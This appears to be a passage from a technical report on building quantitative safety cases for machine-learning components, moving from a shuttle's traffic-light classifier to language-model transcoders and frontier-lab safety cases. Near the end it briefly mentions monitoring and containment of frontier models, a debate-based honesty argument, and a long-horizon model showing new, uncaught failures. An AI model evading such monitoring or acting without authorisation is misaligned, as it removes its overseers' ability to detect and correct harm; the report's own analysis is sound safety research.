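For the first deployment, the abstraction saves no labels if the assessor plans for a test with no failures. Setting a separate bound for each stratum increases the number of labels needed, because the calculation allows for the possibility that the tests missed failures by chance in every stratum at once. With the three strata above and a total doubt of 5%, separate bounds would take about 74,000 failure-free tests instead of 30,000, even with the most efficient allocation.

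The second district may need fewer new labels, but the assessor has to include the doubts about the new claims. The chance that at least one claim is false is no greater than the sum of the doubts about each. Suppose this sum must stay at 5%. The assessor allows 1% for the claim that unobserved combinations make up at most 0.00001 of inputs, which needs about 460,000 unlabelled recordings without a new combination. Counting all inputs with unobserved combinations as failures leaves 0.00009 of the target for the rest. The next table gives the number of new labels the second district would need, depending on the assessor's doubt that the strata's failure rates carry over.

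| Doubt about carry-over | Doubt left for the test | New labelled approaches needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 5,800 |
| 1% | 3% | 9,000 |
| 2% | 2% | 13,500 |
| 3% | 1% | 21,200 |
| 4% | none | no number is enough |

A new random test takes 30,000 labels and does not need the carry-over claim. Reweighting stops saving labels once the doubt about carry-over exceeds about 3.5%. (The sum treats an assessor's doubt and the error rate of a statistical test as the same kind of number, which is a simplification.)

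A doubt below 3.5% would be hard to justify. The 3,000 new labels in the evidence table can rule out only overall failure rates above one in 1,000, which is ten times the target. The survey of signals helps, but covers only the differences the engineers thought to look for. A record of success in other districts would be better evidence. To show with 95% confidence that failure rates carry over in at least 97% of districts, the operator would need 99 successes in a row, each confirmed by a full test.

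A looser target would make the evidence for carry-over easier to collect, but the abstraction would also save less testing. A bound of one in 100 takes only about 300 failure-free tests, and few operators would build and defend an abstraction to avoid labelling 300 images. The approach looks most useful for an operator with many similar sites, expensive labels and a target loose enough that tests at the first few sites can check the carry-over claim.

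The operator should also compare the abstraction with simpler strata based on lighting, weather and lamp type. People can check those categories by looking at the images, and retraining the network does not change them. After retraining, the engineers would have to rebuild the abstraction and again collect evidence of its stability and agreement. The extra work is worthwhile only if hidden features separate failures from successes better than the simpler categories do.

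### Confidence in the whole argument

Even a small doubt can dominate the result. Suppose that an assessor is 95% sure that λ is at most 0.0001 but can give no limit if that claim is false. The probability of an error on the next approach could then be as high as

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0501

This is about 500 times the target. A weaker bound from separate evidence would greatly reduce it. If the assessor were practically certain that λ is at most 0.001, the result would be 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.000145. The operator could support the weaker bound with 10,000 random tests in the second district, because a classifier with a λ above 0.001 would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing them all. This test would be a third the size of a full one and would not depend on the abstraction. The engineers would still need to allow for the remaining excess over the target in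 the fault tree.

Such calculations require a number for each doubt, and assessors may disagree widely on those numbers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found that confidence is hard to quantify, although trying to quantify it can improve a case. A reviewer can often make more progress by investigating specific defeaters. For the shuttle, an unfamiliar lamp in the second district is worth investigating early, because it could defeat the carry-over claim without triggering the monitor.

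Zhao and colleagues describe how operators can accept some of the risk themselves while the evidence is incomplete, and reduce that risk with restrictions that they relax as confidence grows. The shuttle might begin in the second district in daylight only, with a safety driver. The results would count towards a daytime claim but provide little evidence about the failure rate at night.

### Standards, guidance and published uses

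Guidance on safety cases for machine learning does not rule out using an abstraction, but the developer would have to justify it. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method for assuring learned components. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* describes the method's six stages, which cover the scope of the safety case, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The method also builds patterns for the safety case into the development process.

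The shuttle's claims fit this sequence. The fault tree supports the safety requirements, and the recordings belong to data management. The stratified tests belong to verification, where AMLAS calls for data separate from the development data. The monitor belongs to deployment. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) illustrates the method with an object detector for automated driving, which is much like the traffic-light classifier.

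The UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) publishes assurance objectives for autonomous systems and maps them to AMLAS. One objective is that the system tolerates inputs during operation that are inconsistent with its training inputs. A monitor could help meet this objective by detecting such inputs, but the shuttle would also need to respond safely to each alarm, for example by stopping before the junction.

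UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case and lets developers choose their techniques. It also calls for indicators, measured in service, that show whether the case's claims still hold. The alarm rate or the strata's shares could serve this purpose. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, also calls for an assurance argument and includes requirements for datasets, testing and monitoring after release. In aviation, under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, applicants should define the conditions in which a component will operate and show that its data represent them. The shuttle's operator could offer evidence from an abstraction under any of these documents, but would still have to defend the claims in the evidence table.

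Published work on the abstraction has focused on steps that come before the safety case, such as generating tests and detecting attacks. Neither Berthier and colleagues nor Alshareef and colleagues build a safety case. Dong and colleagues, who include two of the abstraction's original developers, later published detailed argument templates for learned classifiers, but these don't include a Bayesian abstraction.

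## Could the approach work for much larger networks?

The traffic-light classifier is a small network with three labels. The published experiments with the Bayesian abstraction also use small image classifiers. Berthier and colleagues tested it on the digit classifier, which has 227,688 parameters, and on a variant with a max-pooling layer, which has 57,336. Alshareef extended the experiments to images of clothing and to the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, again with ten labels. None of these experiments covers an object detector, a controller or a language model. Qwen3-8B, an open language model of modest size by current standards, has about 8 billion parameters, roughly 35,000 times as many as the larger digit classifier.

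### Which costs grow with the network

Extra layers add little computation. With three features per layer and five intervals per feature, each further layer adds three tables of 625 entries each. An abstraction of all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B would have only 65,640 entries, so the engineer would not need to choose which layers to include.

Width is much harder, because each extra parent multiplies the size of its child's table. Qwen3-8B passes 4,096 numbers from layer to layer for every piece of text, and three features could capture very little of that information. Researchers who study language models often extract tens of thousands of features per layer. If a child had 32,768 parents with just two intervals each, on and off, its table would need 2^32,768 rows, a number with almost 10,000 digits.

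An engineer could limit each feature to a few parents. In a layer of 100 two-interval features with at most five parents each, every table would have at most 64 entries and the whole layer at most 6,400. However, the abstraction would lose any dependence on parents the engineer left out.

Another remedy is to keep the features continuous and replace each table with a formula:

child = constant + b₁ × (parent 1) + … + b_q × (parent q) + random noise

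For ten parents, a weighted sum with noise needs 12 numbers (ten weights, a constant and the variance of the noise), while a table with five intervals per feature needs 48,828,125 entries. But a weighted sum can't represent a feature that responds only when two parents are both high. Berthier and colleagues used neither remedy.

Test generation is also hard to scale. DeepConcolic's solver accepts only linear conditions, and max-pooling is not linear. Berthier and colleagues handle max-pooling by requiring the layer to select the same neurons for the new image as for the starting image. Their results suggest that this reduces precision. Language models contain a more complicated operation, attention, which determines how much information to copy from each earlier part of the text. The solver would have to hold those amounts fixed too.

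### Outputs without a fixed set of labels

The other obstacles would remain even with unlimited computing power. An object detector returns a varying number of boxes, and a language model can give many acceptable answers to one question, so an assessor has to define failure before estimating λ. For a model that works as an agent, the assessor might count a task as a failure if the model did anything unauthorised during it. Each input is then a whole task, and λ is the probability of failure per task.

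A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a hidden feature has a separate value at each token. A task of 10,000 tokens therefore gives 10,000 values for a feature that has only one node in the abstraction. The engineer could average them, but if the feature matters at only one token, its value there would barely affect the average. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) tests features trained for averages over one turn of a conversation. On 300 conversations of two to six turns, these features explained the model's computation better than features trained on single tokens and averaged afterwards.

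The operational profile is also harder to define. A steering network that drifts left will receive more images from the left side of the lane, so its behaviour changes its inputs. Users keep finding new tasks for language models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. That use revealed new kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new evaluations. A log of earlier use could not have supplied the right strata or their shares.

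### Replacing part of a language model

The closest work on large models uses sparse feature dictionaries. A layer can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A dictionary has many more features than the layer has neurons, but it is trained so that only a few are active at once. PCA instead keeps a few features, each of which has a value for every input.

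In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) use such dictionaries to build a replacement model. Each layer of a language model normally has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The replacement model keeps the attention parts but uses a cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLPs.

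Each of the transcoder's features becomes active if a weighted sum of the values entering a layer's MLP passes a threshold. The feature then adds a fixed pattern, scaled by its activation, to the output of that MLP and all later ones. Suppose one feature has an activation of 2 and the pattern (0.5, 0, 1), and another has an activation of 1 and the pattern (0, 3, 0). Together they produce (1, 3, 2). If the real MLP's output was (1, 3.5, 2), the error is (0, 0.5, 0). Training reduces the squared error over all layers, with a penalty for using many features.

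Results for three language models show that the method scales much further than probability tables. The last row comes from *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The two teams' error measures are similar but may not be identical.

| Original model | Features in total | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 18-layer test model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
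| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

Zhuo and colleagues found that some layers are much harder to explain than others. With ten active features in every layer, the unexplained share of the variance was over 40% in layers 15 to 19 but under 4% in the last layer. Letting the number vary by layer, within a shared total of 360, reduced the average unexplained share from 27.6% to 27.1%. An engineer building a Bayesian abstraction might likewise do better to use more features for some layers than for others.

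A replacement model can be larger than the original network, however. The transcoder for Qwen3-8B has about 94 billion weights, more than eleven times as many as the language model, because each feature has a separate pattern for every later layer. The transcoder is easier to study only because so few features are active at once. It also contains no probability tables, so it does not directly show how often a combination of features will occur.

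### How often the replacement gives the same output

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict.

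*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a much smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from the memory tasks under study. The prompts are too different for a fair comparison with the 50% figure. If mismatches were independent, 98.7% agreement per token would give only a 27% chance of matching 100 tokens in a row.

Small errors can also build up inside the network, so replacements that each fit well separately may not work when combined. *DifFRACT* (2026) therefore tests an image generator with all 32 of its MLPs replaced at once.

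A lower reconstruction error does not guarantee that a simplified model behaves more like the original either. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active of a model's own neurons and trained a simple linear correction to their output. The resulting model matched the original's next-token probabilities more closely than transcoders did, although its reconstruction error was much higher. Some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct apparently has little effect on the output.

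### What the error terms carry

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model to study a single prompt. They add back the transcoder's error for each MLP, which is (0, 0.5, 0) in the small example, and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The output then matches the original model's exactly, even if the transcoder is poor. An attribution graph shows how the prompt's tokens, the active features and the errors contribute to that output.

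Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt through features alone. The completeness score gives partial credit. It is the average share of a node's input that does not come directly from an error, with nodes weighted by their influence.

Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error. The feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error. The replacement score is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. If the output has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.8, the completeness score is (0.80 + 0.8 × 0.75) / 1.8, or about 0.78.

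One of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs has similar scores, 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, so errors account for 39% of the traced influence. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the replacement score for the same prompt falls to 0.37, while completeness hardly changes. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, two small language models.

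These graphs also provide some evidence of how much a sparse graph can capture. For one prompt, completeness was 0.87 when Ameisen and colleagues kept 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. But each graph covers a single prompt, so a collection of them has the same weakness in a safety case as a collection of local robustness proofs.

Ameisen and colleagues also look for connections that hold across prompts. The transcoder's weights alone are misleading, because two features can have a strong connection but never be active together. The researchers therefore multiply the connection by the upstream feature's average activation, in which tokens count for more when the downstream feature is strongly active on them. If the two features are never active together, the result is zero. An engineer could use this measure to choose a few parents for each node in a Bayesian abstraction, although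 it handles inhibition poorly.

A feature graph can still describe the wrong mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in the local replacement model and made the corresponding changes in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. In one example, per-layer transcoders show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges these repeated steps, so its graph doesn't show the features reinforcing each other.

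### Using these figures in a reliability claim

An assessor could try to apply the earlier bound, λ ≤ λ_B + d, to a replacement model, where d is the probability that the replacement and the original model disagree. With 50% agreement, the bound is at least 0.5. With 98.7% agreement, it is at least 0.013, or 130 times the traffic-light target. For a local replacement model, d is zero on the chosen prompt, but only because the model adds the errors back.

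A replacement score of 0.8 would not help either. It describes how influence divides between features and errors. It does not mean that the explanation is right for 80% of prompts or that the model fails on at most 20%, since a model could have a perfect score and still give wrong answers.

The features could still help group inputs. Suppose an assessor divides an agent's tasks by whether a feature associated with passwords was ever active, and people check random tasks from each group. As with the shuttle's strata, the estimate of λ is valid even if the replacement model reproduces only half of the original model's outputs.

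Applying the failure rates to a new set of users would require more evidence, including that the features are stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders twice on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. When the transcoders had about 32,000 features, some 9,800 had a close match in the other run, but when they had a million, only 22,000 did, or about 2%. Most of the matching features corresponded to single neurons. This weakens the case for preferring learned features to neurons, at least in the later layers of language models, where single-neuron features are common.

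Updates to the network are another problem. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed one fact in a language model and kept the old transcoder. The replacement score typically fell by about 0.3 on prompts about that fact, but barely moved on prompts about related, unedited facts. Training the transcoder further on general text did not restore the score. An average over all prompts could easily hide this drop, so an assessor would need to test the changed behaviour directly.

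### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, have adopted the term "safety case", but their arguments differ from the shuttle's. Anthropic published sketches of possible arguments in 2024 and said a case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe. It left detailed quantitative assessments for a full case, which it expected could run to hundreds of pages.

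*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that training a model through debate could make it honest. The argument needs four claims: the model has become good at debate, being good at debate implies that it is mostly honest, it will stay honest during deployment, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The last two resemble the shuttle's claims about monitoring and fallbacks, but the sketch depends on solving open research problems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises frontier safety cases from the perspective of established safety engineering.

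OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in frontier AI training on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and not deployment. Their three main parts are alignment training, containment and monitoring. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

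The guidelines also require senior approval and a description of the remaining risk. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Neither account of the guidelines mentions an abstracted model of the network or a numerical limit on failure probability.

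By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolating the model from the internet, because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. The reviewers judge whether the combined protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access. The corresponding judgement for the shuttle depends on a numerical target and a count of labelled tests.
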